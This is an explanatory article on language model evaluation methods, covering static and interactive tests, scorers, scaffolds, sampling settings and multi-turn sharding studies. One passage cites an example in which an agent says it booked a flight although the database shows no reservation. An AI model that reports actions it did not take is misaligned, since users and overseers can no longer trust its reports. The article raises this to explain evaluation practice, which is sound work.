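# How language model evaluations are run: static and interactive tests, test data, scoring and software

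## What an evaluation run consists of

A language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question or completing a half-written computer program. An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the model a set of inputs, applies a scoring rule to its responses and reports the result, usually as a single percentage. Developers run evaluations to see whether a change in training helped, companies to choose between models, and government institutes to learn whether a model could assist with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. A *benchmark* is a set of inputs that many people reuse, together with a way of scoring the responses.

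A sentence like "the model scored 80% on this benchmark" leaves out most of how the score was produced, and there is no standard procedure that readers can assume was followed. NIST, the US standards agency, writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

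### One request from start to finish

An imaginary online shop uses a language model to run its support chat. A customer writes that she wants to return the lamp from her order and get her money back. The order, a $60 kettle and a $35 lamp, arrived twelve days ago. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and refunds of up to $100 without a manager, provided the customer's identity checks out. The right result is therefore a $35 refund for the lamp, with the kettle left alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sketches a similar refund task, and the scoring below follows that sketch.

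To turn this request into a test, someone has to write down the customer's message, the policy, the contents of the shop's database before the conversation starts, and whatever a scorer needs to tell a good result from a bad one. Together these make one *item*. Fifty such items, including some requests the agent should refuse, would make a small benchmark.

The model receives a *prompt*, a single text containing the shop's instructions, the policy, a list of available actions and the customer's message. Software splits the prompt into *tokens*, pieces of text ranging from a single character to a whole word, and replaces each with a number. As Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* explains, the model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model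 produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit.

*Sampling settings* control how the software picks from the model's probabilities, and the most familiar setting is *temperature*. Suppose the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "exchange" 0.4. At temperature 1, the software picks with exactly those probabilities. At temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At 0.5, this makes the probabilities about 0.69 and 0.31. At zero, the software always picks "refund". Above zero, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

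To issue a refund rather than just reply to the customer, the model needs *tools*. It uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a refund function with the amount 35. The surrounding software, called the *scaffold*, reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. An *agent* is a model that works over several steps in this way, and its *environment* is the software it acts on, here the shop's database and payment system. In a good attempt, the agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the policy, issues the refund, sends a confirmation and tells the customer what it has done.

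All of that leaves a *transcript*, the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and a changed database. The two may not match. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but the database contains no reservation. A *scorer* can check either the transcript or the database. Anthropic's refund example uses several scorers. One checks that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, another that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and a third that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A second language model, called an *LLM judge* (LLM means large language model), assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The evaluator must also decide how to combine these results. The item might count as passed only if every check succeeds, or it might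 pass if a weighted total reaches a threshold.

If the agent attempts each item once, the overall score is the share of items it passes, so 38 passes out of 50 gives 76%. If it attempts each item several times, the evaluator has to choose how to combine the results. Provided the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them will succeed on all three of three attempts only about 42% of the time, as Anthropic calculates, and on at least one of the three about 98% of the time. These two measures are usually called pass^k and pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass^k is more relevant to a shop whose customers each get one conversation, while pass@k may be more relevant to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts.

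The *evaluation harness* is the software that loads the items, queries the model, calls the scorers and finally writes a log. A useful log holds the prompts, settings and transcripts as well as the scores, because a failed item alone does not show whether the agent made a mistake or the scorer rejected a valid solution. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

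Many tests are much simpler than this, and in some the model writes nothing. A test writer could reduce the lamp case to a question with two possible answers, "refund approved" and "declined", and have the software read the probability the model assigns to each. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Evaluators usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead, and the sum is the answer's *log-probability*. Suppose the model gives "refund" 0.4, then "approved" 0.6, while "declined" is a single token at 0.3. The log-probabilities are −1.43 and −1.20, so "declined" scores higher. Dividing each by its number of tokens, a common correction for the advantage of short answers, gives −0.71 and −1.20, so "refund approved" now scores higher even though the model is the same. According to Open Evals, most models that companies offer over the internet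 do not return log-probabilities, so evaluators can score only their written answers.

### What the test measures and how it runs

The shop still has to decide what it wants to measure. It might measure accuracy, such as whether the right amount went to the right person, or safety, such as whether the agent refuses when a stranger asks for the customer's address. It might also measure reliability, meaning whether the agent handles the same request correctly tomorrow and when the customer misspells half the words. One set of transcripts could be used to measure more than one of these.

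Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey from SAP Labs, part of the business-software company SAP, build their whole classification on this division. On one side they put *objectives*, what to evaluate. These are the agent's behaviour as a user sees it (task completion, output quality, speed, cost), its capabilities (tool use, planning, memory, work with other agents), its reliability, and its safety and alignment. On the other side they put *process*, how to evaluate, under five headings:

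- interaction mode: whether the agent responds to fixed inputs or to users and surroundings that respond in turn
- evaluation data: where the items come from, including ready-made benchmarks
- metric computation: whether code, a language model or a person does the scoring
- tooling: the software that runs the test and reports on it
- evaluation context: the setting in which the agent acts, from an imitation of a payment service to the live one

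The division works well for most purposes. The shop can switch from measuring accuracy to measuring politeness and keep the same items, simulated customer and database. The division is less clean for reliability, because measuring consistency requires running each item repeatedly, and the number of repetitions is a decision about process. The five process headings also overlap. The survey lists WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out browser tasks, under interaction mode, data and context. This is reasonable, because a benchmark of this kind comes with all three choices already made, but it means that the headings are more useful for checking that every choice has been considered than for sorting benchmarks into categories.

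The survey has no process heading for the prompt, the sampling settings, the scaffold or the statistical uncertainty of the result. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, covers some of these. It proposes a 27-question questionnaire for documenting evaluations of every kind, with five headings: Context (who made the evaluation, when and why), Scope (what it measures), Structure (its data), Method (how it works) and Alignment (whether it is reliable and measures what it claims to). The Method section divides the procedure into seven steps: choosing inputs, formatting the prompt, setting the generation parameters, cleaning up the output, scoring, aggregating, and statistical analysis and reporting. Besides the prompt, the settings and the statistics, the questionnaire covers the test's purpose and validity, which are also missing from the process side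 of the SAP list.

The factsheet also has gaps, mostly in how it covers agents. It has no heading for the scaffold or the environment, and its "dynamic" data category covers both tests that adapt to the model's responses and question sets that are updated occasionally. For example, its sample entry for MT-Bench lists 80 questions of two turns each but classifies the design as dynamic. To describe the lamp refund example, an evaluator would need both schemes and an extra line for the scaffold.

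### The same model with a different score

Each of these choices can turn a pass into a fail, or a fail into a pass, even if the model stays the same. The table below varies the lamp item one choice at a time. The first five rows follow the SAP headings, and the last three add choices missing from that list.

| Choice | One version | Another version | What can happen to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
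| Interaction mode | A prewritten chat in which the customer has already given her order number | A simulated customer who gives it only when asked | An agent that never asks fails only with the simulated customer |
| Data | The order arrived 12 days ago | It arrived 30 days ago, and the policy is vague about the last day | A refund is right or wrong depending on how the item's writer read the policy |
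| Metric computation | A check of the database | A search for the words "refund processed" in the reply | A correct refund announced in other words fails the search |
| Tooling | The harness tries again after a network error | The harness records a failure | A fault in the connection lowers the agent's score |
| Context | An imitation payment service that accepts every refund | A copy of the real one, which requires a registered return first | An agent that skips the registration passes only with the imitation |
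| Prompt | The policy stands in the prompt | The agent has to look the policy up | An agent that guesses at the policy passes less often |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | An agent near the edge passes on some attempts and fails on others |
| Scaffold | A limit of 10 turns | A limit of 30 turns | A slow but correct agent passes only under the higher limit |

The measured effect of such differences on a whole benchmark's score varies a great deal from one choice to another. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, discusses GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four widely used software packages each word the prompt for these questions differently, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5 or 1. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and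 got averages between 74% and 80%. It found no statistically significant difference; on a single pass through 198 questions, a score in that range has a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates) of about three points. The wording of the prompt may therefore hardly matter for a recent model on a short written test.

For agents, the software around the model can change the score substantially. On SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software projects, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also cites a figure from the developer MiniMax, whose model's score on tau-bench, a test made of simulated customer-service conversations, differed by 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface carried the messages. These are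 2025 models, and Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to newer ones.

The computer an evaluation runs on can also affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time, varying only the available memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher with the most generous setup than with the strictest. Part of the increase came from fewer crashes. The rest came from the larger machine in effect making the test easier. Agents could succeed with methods, such as installing large software packages, that didn't work on the smaller one.

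The largest change in this group involves the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computed results of scientific papers. According to Anthropic, a researcher there found that the scorer rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the 53-point gain.

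NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluation bodies, distinguishes generating a model's outputs from judging them. Evaluators should judge the outputs of every model under comparison in the same way. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of its abilities. Two honest evaluators with different aims can therefore publish different numbers for the same model on the same benchmark, and a reader can reconcile them only if both have disclosed their procedure.

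Understanding a published percentage requires answering five questions. Were all the test inputs fixed in advance, or did some depend on the model's responses? Are the items sound, and has the model seen them in training? Does the scorer accept good responses and reject bad ones? How much might the percentage change on another run or with other items? Could another team reproduce it using only what the publisher has disclosed?

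## How static and interactive tests differ

The prewritten version of the lamp chat is a *static* test. The other version is an *interactive* test, in which a second language model plays the customer and gives the order number only when asked.

To put the difference exactly, call the inputs that a test supplies x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and the model's answers y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. In a static test, the writer fixes every x before the model answers anything. In an interactive test, each new input comes from a process P that takes the model's earlier answers into account:

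xₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". P must give different results for at least some different answers. It can be a database that returns the same record for the same query every time, or a simulated customer whose wording varies from run to run. A test is interactive if swapping one of the model's answers for another could change the next input.

Here x covers only what the test supplies. The full prompt also contains the model's own earlier answers, so in a multi-turn chat it can differ between models even when the test is static. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, add that the dependence has to matter for the evaluation and that there has to be a loop through something outside the model, such as a tool, a user or another agent. A model that writes out its reasoning and then revises it does not meet the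 second condition.

### Turns, reactions and timing

People often confuse whether a test is static or interactive with how many exchanges it has or whether it happens before or after release. These three properties vary independently, as some ways of testing the shop's agent show.

| Test | Messages from the user | Do inputs react? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice exam on the refund policy | One | No | Before release |
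| A prewritten chat | Several | No | Before release |
| One request that the agent carries out on an imitation website | One | Yes | Before release |
| A chat with a simulated customer | Several | Yes | Before release |
| Last month's customer questions, put to an updated agent | One | No | After release |
| Monitoring of live chats | Several | Yes | After release |

The SAP Labs survey by Mohammadi and colleagues merges the last two columns. It contrasts offline evaluation, which uses static datasets, with online evaluation, which includes reactive simulations, people in the loop and monitoring of live systems. But an imitation website is more like a static test than live monitoring, because the evaluator can reset it, start every agent from the same state, repeat the run a hundred times and know the right result beforehand. None of this is possible with live customers, and a mistaken refund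 costs real money. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "online" whether a test can be repeated. An interactive test can also run without a network connection. *InteractBench* (2026), for example, packages each of its programming problems with a local program that answers the solver's queries.

A test with a fixed set of tasks can still be interactive. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) surveyed 14,767 papers that introduced or updated an evaluation resource. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share involving interaction rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, while the share with a fixed collection of questions, tasks or starting states stayed near 95%. A language model assigned these labels and Wang did not measure their accuracy, but the rise in interaction is larger than an assumed 5% error could explain. In many newer benchmarks, then, the designer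 sets where each attempt starts, and the agent's actions affect what it encounters next.

### Hard cases

Published work classifies MT-Bench as both static and dynamic. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote its two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In one question, the first message requests a travel blog post about Hawaii and the second is "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." Every model gets the same second message and applies it to its own post. The test is static by the criterion above, because no answer could change the second message, but Eval Factsheets labels it dynamic. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) calls MT-Bench static when discussing its questions and dynamic when discussing its scoring, which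 a language model does.

Kim and colleagues counted 27 second questions that depend on the model's first answer and 53 that don't. A dependent question can stop making sense if the first answer is off topic. For example, the model DeepSeek-Math answered a request for four headlines with irrelevant code, and the next message was still a request to make the second headline more casual, which a live user would not have sent.

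A test writer can avoid this by replaying a recorded conversation, including its answers, up to some turn and having the model answer only the last message. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) supplies a ready-made first exchange in this way for six of its task types. A replay that stops after one new answer is static, and the model in effect receives one long prompt. This tests how well a model continues from someone else's good answers, but may reveal little about whether the model would have got that far alone.

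The trade-off is older than chatbots. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that answer a series of questions about a passage. It compared a live questioner with a full replay and with a mixed version that, like MT-Bench, keeps the recorded questions but inserts the system's own answers. In 100 mixed conversations, 23% of the questions became invalid. In one, the system failed to name a band's first song, but the next question was still "How did it fare?"

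A single maths question is hard to classify if the model answers it by writing code, running it and reading the output. The output depends on the code, so by the formula the test is interactive. Xuan and colleagues would not count it as interactive if the tool call is only hidden computation that leaves the evidence and the state of the test unchanged. The disagreement is about what is being tested. Someone comparing models would treat the code interpreter as outside the model and its output as a new input, while someone comparing finished products, each with its own interpreter, would treat each product as receiving one fixed question. Evaluators need to state whether they are testing the model or the product.

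In an adaptive exam, the next question depends on how well the candidate has done so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built one for language models. They used the results of 102 models to estimate each question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model of ability θ then answers correctly with probability

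p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

After each answer, the software re-estimates θ and picks the unused question with the highest *information*, a²p(1 − p), which measures how much the answer will improve the estimate's precision. With a = 1, a question whose difficulty equals θ has an information of 0.25, and one two units harder has about 0.10. Strong models therefore soon get harder questions than weak models do.

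The questions a model gets depend on its earlier answers over the whole exam. But nothing responds to the model within a single question, and it need not see its previous answers. It is clearest to apply the criterion to one question at a time and call this a static test with adaptive selection. Hofmann and colleagues use "static" differently, for benchmarks that give every model the same questions.

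### What follows when inputs react

In an interactive test, the inputs depend on the model's earlier responses, so two models don't take quite the same test. For example, one agent might ask a simulated customer for the order number and get it, while another asks the customer to describe the problem and gets a long complaint. Evaluators want to measure some of this difference, since a good agent makes the conversation easier. The rest is luck, because a simulated customer may be more forthcoming on one run than on the next.

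Errors can also carry forward. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and mistakes can't be corrected, the chance that all t steps succeed is pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 37%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to calculate the task length that a model completes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln p. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

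Actual models can do worse than this, because accuracy per step may itself fall. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when the whole history was wrong. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models from the same family and found that they stayed accurate when they only had to increase a counter by one, although the running total had failed.

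Errors can spread through the history of a static test too, since the user's messages in the running-total experiment were fixed. In an interactive test, they can also spread through the environment. If the agent refunds the kettle by mistake, the wrong refund stays in the database however well the agent reasons afterwards. An interactive test also adds a way to recover, because the customer may point out the mistake.

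In an interactive test, a model's score depends partly on who or what replies to it. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild a web page they could not see by submitting drafts and asking yes-or-no questions for 20 rounds. A second model described the page at the start, answered the questions and marked the result. Grok-4.1-fast scored 57.2 when the second model was Qwen-VL-Max and 31.3 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the second model both answered and marked, the lower score could come from less useful answers, stricter marking or both. The four models under test finished in the same order with either second model, so in this test the choice of second model affected the ranking much less than the scores.

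Interactive tests are also more expensive to run. When Yue and colleagues tested models on hard maths problems, one interactive attempt used 1.3 to 7.9 times as many tokens as one direct answer, not counting the tokens of the model that replied to the one being tested. Xuan and colleagues also point to the expense of environments that keep their state, repeated runs, and storing and judging long transcripts.

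### Are static tests enough for comparing models?

With costs like these, static tests look attractive, and many evaluators only want to know which of several models is better. The case that static tests suffice for this has four premises:

1. Every model receives the same inputs, so differences in score come from the models.
2. The writer can settle the right answers in advance, so scoring is objective.
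3. Repetition is cheap, so evaluators can make chance errors small.
4. Models that rank higher on static tests also rank higher in use.

In a static test, the inputs are the same by design. Objectivity depends partly on how the writer builds the test, but whether an answer key accepts good answers is an empirical question. The claims about cheap repetition and rankings are entirely empirical.

Giving every model the same messages doesn't always give them the same problem, as DeepSeek-Math's missing headlines show. Single questions and replayed conversations avoid this, but they also keep each model's own mistakes out of the test. How often fixed messages cause this problem has to be measured. The 23% figure comes from a 2021 system, and a stronger one would probably derail fewer conversations.

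Comparing models may not require giving them identical inputs. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Hofmann and colleagues gave different models different questions and got more valid and less variable results than random sampling gave, with a fiftieth of the questions. This worked because they had estimated the difficulty of every question beforehand. Nobody has such estimates for each turn of a conversation that develops during the test.

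Whether a test is static or interactive does not determine whether its scoring is objective. Most MT-Bench questions are static but open-ended, with no reference answer, while checking the shop's database gives an exact result for an interactive refund task. Some problems also have no useful static form. Yue and colleagues collected 46 puzzles, each a short paradoxical story with a hidden explanation, chosen so that the story alone would not be enough to solve them. All six models scored zero when they had to answer at once, so that version could not rank them. Given 20 rounds to ask questions or propose answers, they solved between 4.3% and 30.4% of the puzzles.

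Xuan and colleagues find that many interactive benchmarks record a whole sequence of actions but score only whether the task succeeded. An exact check of the final result ignores most of what happened on the way, so the extra evidence, which costs money to collect, often goes unused.

The strongest premise is that static tests are cheap to repeat. A score of 30.4% on 46 puzzles has a standard error of almost seven percentage points, and the cost of each interactive attempt discourages evaluators from adding puzzles or runs. Yue and colleagues object that repeated direct answers underestimate models. On 52 hard maths problems, several independent attempts did roughly 20% to 50% worse than one interactive attempt that used about as many tokens. But the judge in the interactive attempts had the reference solution and told the model which intermediate steps were right. The gap therefore partly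 reflects that help, and it doesn't show that repeated static testing is a poor way to compare unaided models.

The argument depends mostly on whether models rank the same in static and interactive tests, because a precise static score is of little use to the shop if the order changes once the models talk to customers. The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that two of their four systems swapped places when people asked the questions live, and that the lead between the top two shrank from 2.3 points to 0.1. The order is safer to compare than the size of the lead, because the static replay measured word overlap with a reference and the live version measured accuracy.

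Kim and colleagues tested models on 500 maths questions and gave them feedback after wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math got 30.3% right on first answers, compared with 25.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. After two rounds of feedback, Llama was ahead, with 55.2% to Qwen's 48.3%. First-answer accuracy was evidently a poor guide to how well a model would use feedback.

*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work from first-person images, includes a static version of its 120 interactive tasks. Eight models scored higher on the static version. An equal increase for every model would not affect comparisons between them, but many tasks were solved only in the static version or only in the interactive one. Some of this is due to chance, since each model tried each static item once, but the pattern also suggests that the two versions test partly different skills.

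There are still good arguments for static tests. The best system stayed in first place in both Li and colleagues' comparison and Kim and colleagues', which is enough for someone choosing a single system. Interactive rankings may not carry over to real use either, and Xuan and colleagues warn that agents can learn the regularities of a simulator instead of the skill it is meant to test. Many uses also involve only one exchange. If the shop wants a model to sort incoming emails by topic, a static test on a good sample of emails is close to the real job. But the refund agent has to get an order number from a customer who hasn't offered it, so a static ranking is a guess until someone checks it against conversations.

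## Spreading a one-shot task over a conversation

An evaluator can measure how much worse a model performs in conversation by taking a task the model handles well in one message and spreading the same information over several. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) built such a test from existing static benchmarks. They split each complete instruction into pieces called *shards*, and a simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn.

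One example is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to have 60. The sharded version splits the problem into five pieces.

| Turn | What the user reveals | What the model can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The fight is with Jay's sister | Nothing yet |
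| 3 | Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour | A rate, but no target |
| 4 | Jay needs 60 | 60 / 20 = 3 hours, which is wrong |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours |

The procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o proposes the shards, and the researchers check and edit them. The first shard gives the overall aim, each of the others adds a detail, and together they contain everything in the original.
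2. The simulated user, played by the cheaper model GPT-4o-mini, sends the first shard. The model under test replies however it likes, with no warning that more information will follow.
3. GPT-4o-mini also sorts the reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempted answer. If the reply contains an answer, the software extracts it and applies the original benchmark's scorer.
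4. A correct answer ends the conversation. Otherwise, the simulated user picks the unused shard that fits best, rewords it and sends it. The conversation also ends when no shards are left.

The test is interactive because the simulated user's choice of the next shard depends on the model's reply. If the reply is a question about how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulated user will probably give that detail next. After reading several hundred conversations, Laban and colleagues found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

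### Separating the turns from the wording

Splitting an instruction also rewords it and can lose details. If a model did worse on the five messages than on the original problem, either the turns or the new wording could be responsible. Laban and colleagues therefore ran every task in three versions. The *full* version gives the original instruction in one message, the *sharded* version is the conversation, and the *concatenated* version lists all the shards as bullets in one message. The concatenated version is the control because it keeps the wording of the shards but removes the turns. If a model does well on it but badly on the sharded version, the drop must come from receiving the information over several turns.

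The 600 instructions came from six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other programs, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues ran each version of each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, at temperature 1.

Every model did worse on the sharded version of every task. Concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of the full scores, so rewording explains little of the loss. The paper's headline result is a fall from about 90% to 65%. It also reports a relative loss of 39%, which is a different average, calculated for each model across the tasks and then averaged over the models. No model averages 90% across all six tasks, since captions and summaries get low marks even in the full version, but the stronger models come close to 90% on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

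Laban and colleagues defined two measures over the ten runs of an instruction to separate lost ability from lost consistency. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of the scores, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full to the sharded versions, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models mainly become less consistent.

This conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that passes two runs out of ten and a model that passes eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude therefore measures whether a model can succeed occasionally, which is closer to pass@k than to what a user can expect from one conversation. For that user, the fall in the average score matters more than how it is divided between aptitude and unreliability.

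Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability much less in conversations than in single messages. GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when the temperature went from 1 to 0. On sharded instructions, it was still about 30 with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues explain that a one-token difference in an early reply can change everything after it, and that models are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0.

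In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, Laban and colleagues varied the number of shards from one to eight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two, so the drop isn't limited to requests split into five or more tiny messages, which may seem unnatural. The number of turns can't fully explain the drop, though, because scores did not fall when the same two models translated a German document that they received two sentences per turn. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation valid, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changed the whole answer.

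### Newer models

The strongest models in that experiment were from early 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the full and sharded versions on five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still lost accuracy on the sharded version. GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 13.7 percentage points, Grok 4.5, which scored highest on the full instructions, by 16.4, and the older GPT-4o by 19.3.

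The size of GPT-4o's drop also depends on the details of the procedure. Averaging its six task scores in Laban and colleagues' results gives 73 for the full version and 45 for the sharded one, a drop of 28 points. Li and colleagues found a drop of 19.3 points, but they used temperature 0 instead of 1, capped the length of replies and scored only the last answer instead of every attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop of 13.7 points should be compared with the 19.3, which comes from the same study. The comparison suggests some progress, but less than the 28-point drop would imply.

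*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied sharding to systems that search a document collection before answering. It tested ten models on 750 questions that require combining several facts, using 1.5 million simulated conversations. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. When the search used all the user's messages so far, scores fell by 5.1 points on average, or 11.7%. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, although its results varied almost twice as much from run to run. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in both versions, lost 5.4 points.

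None of these studies included the strongest models available in late 2026, so the size of the loss for those models is unknown.

### Do a model's own answers mislead it?

Laban and colleagues noticed that models often answer too early, guess missing details and then stick to the result. In the snowball example, a model that has already answered "three hours" might adjust that answer instead of recalculating, in which case its own earlier reply would contribute to the error.

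One of their experiments gives some evidence for this. After a sharded conversation, they added a last message that repeated every shard. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same list without the earlier conversation. The conversation evidently still lowered the score. Because it contained both the user's fragments and the model's replies, the result doesn't separate their effects.

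Li and colleagues tested how much the model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which is only about a seventh of the average gap between full and sharded instructions.

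The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores for writing program commands rose by 0.223, while those for writing Python fell by 0.133, perhaps because the deleted replies contained usable code. Among the pass-or-fail tasks, deleting the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

Some of these reversals would happen if the model just answered again. To measure this, Li and colleagues regenerated the final answer in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, leaving the history unchanged. Neutral replies scored 0.358 higher than this control, so the history lowered the scores in these conversations. They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the full version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure is harder to interpret because,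 with several replacements tried, one could have improved the result by chance. Compared with unedited reruns on the Qwen subset, single replacements scored 0.085 higher on average, with 57 better, 35 worse and 127 unchanged.

When the user asks new questions during a conversation, a falling score may have little to do with the model's earlier mistakes. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups from an online forum where verified physicians had answered. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Munnangi and Savage then replaced the model's earlier answers with the physicians'. This should have raised the score if the model's own errors had caused the fall, but GPT-5 dropped further, to 50.0. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, from 47.3 to 50.8, still far below its 72.3 on first questions.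 Munnangi and Savage conclude that the follow-up questions are harder. The result rules out the models' own errors as the main cause, but the experiment can't separate the effect of harder questions from that of a long conversation, because it had no version that put the whole case into one message.

The simulated user may also cause some of the failures. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that users in the sharding test never correct a wrong assumption, though many real people would. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, and reports that rewriting the user's input recovers much of the lost performance. Training can also close most of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce in conversation what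 they already did with the complete instruction. The models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Both results suggest that models have the necessary ability but fail to use it, which fits the modest fall in aptitude.

### When the request keeps growing

Sharding keeps the task the same, but programmers often ask for one thing, get it and then ask for a change. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier code still works after such changes. They turned each of 542 short Python tasks into a conversation with eight fixed user messages. The user first asks for a function, then asks the model, one message at a time, to reject invalid input, accept more kinds of input, store results for reuse, add a feature, reorganise the code into a class, add logging and finally make it faster. After every turn,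 they reran the original task's tests.

Across six models, behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation stopped working in 40% to 73% of tasks. The largest losses came after the requests to reject invalid input and to accept more kinds of input. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, but none from the latest generation.

These percentages don't isolate the effect of spreading the task over a conversation, because the program has to do much more by the eighth turn than at the start, and the study has no version in which the model receives all eight requirements at once. The changes may also conflict with the tests. A model that has to reject invalid input must guess which unusual inputs the original tests still expect it to accept. The study is better evidence of a practical risk that a model will satisfy the latest request but break something requested earlier,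 which a scorer that checks only the latest request would miss.

Ma and colleagues also added a check that ran the earlier tests on each new version. If a test failed, the model tried once more, starting from the last working version. With this check, DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9%. A programmer would need to have good tests already written to get a similar benefit.

### Holding other things constant

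Two other designs avoid cutting up instructions. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's reply late in a conversation with its reply to the same question asked alone. The earlier messages are on related topics, but the last question makes sense without them. For example, a user might ask about repotting and sunlight before asking how often to water a fern. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies in advance, so every model continues from the same history and the test is static.

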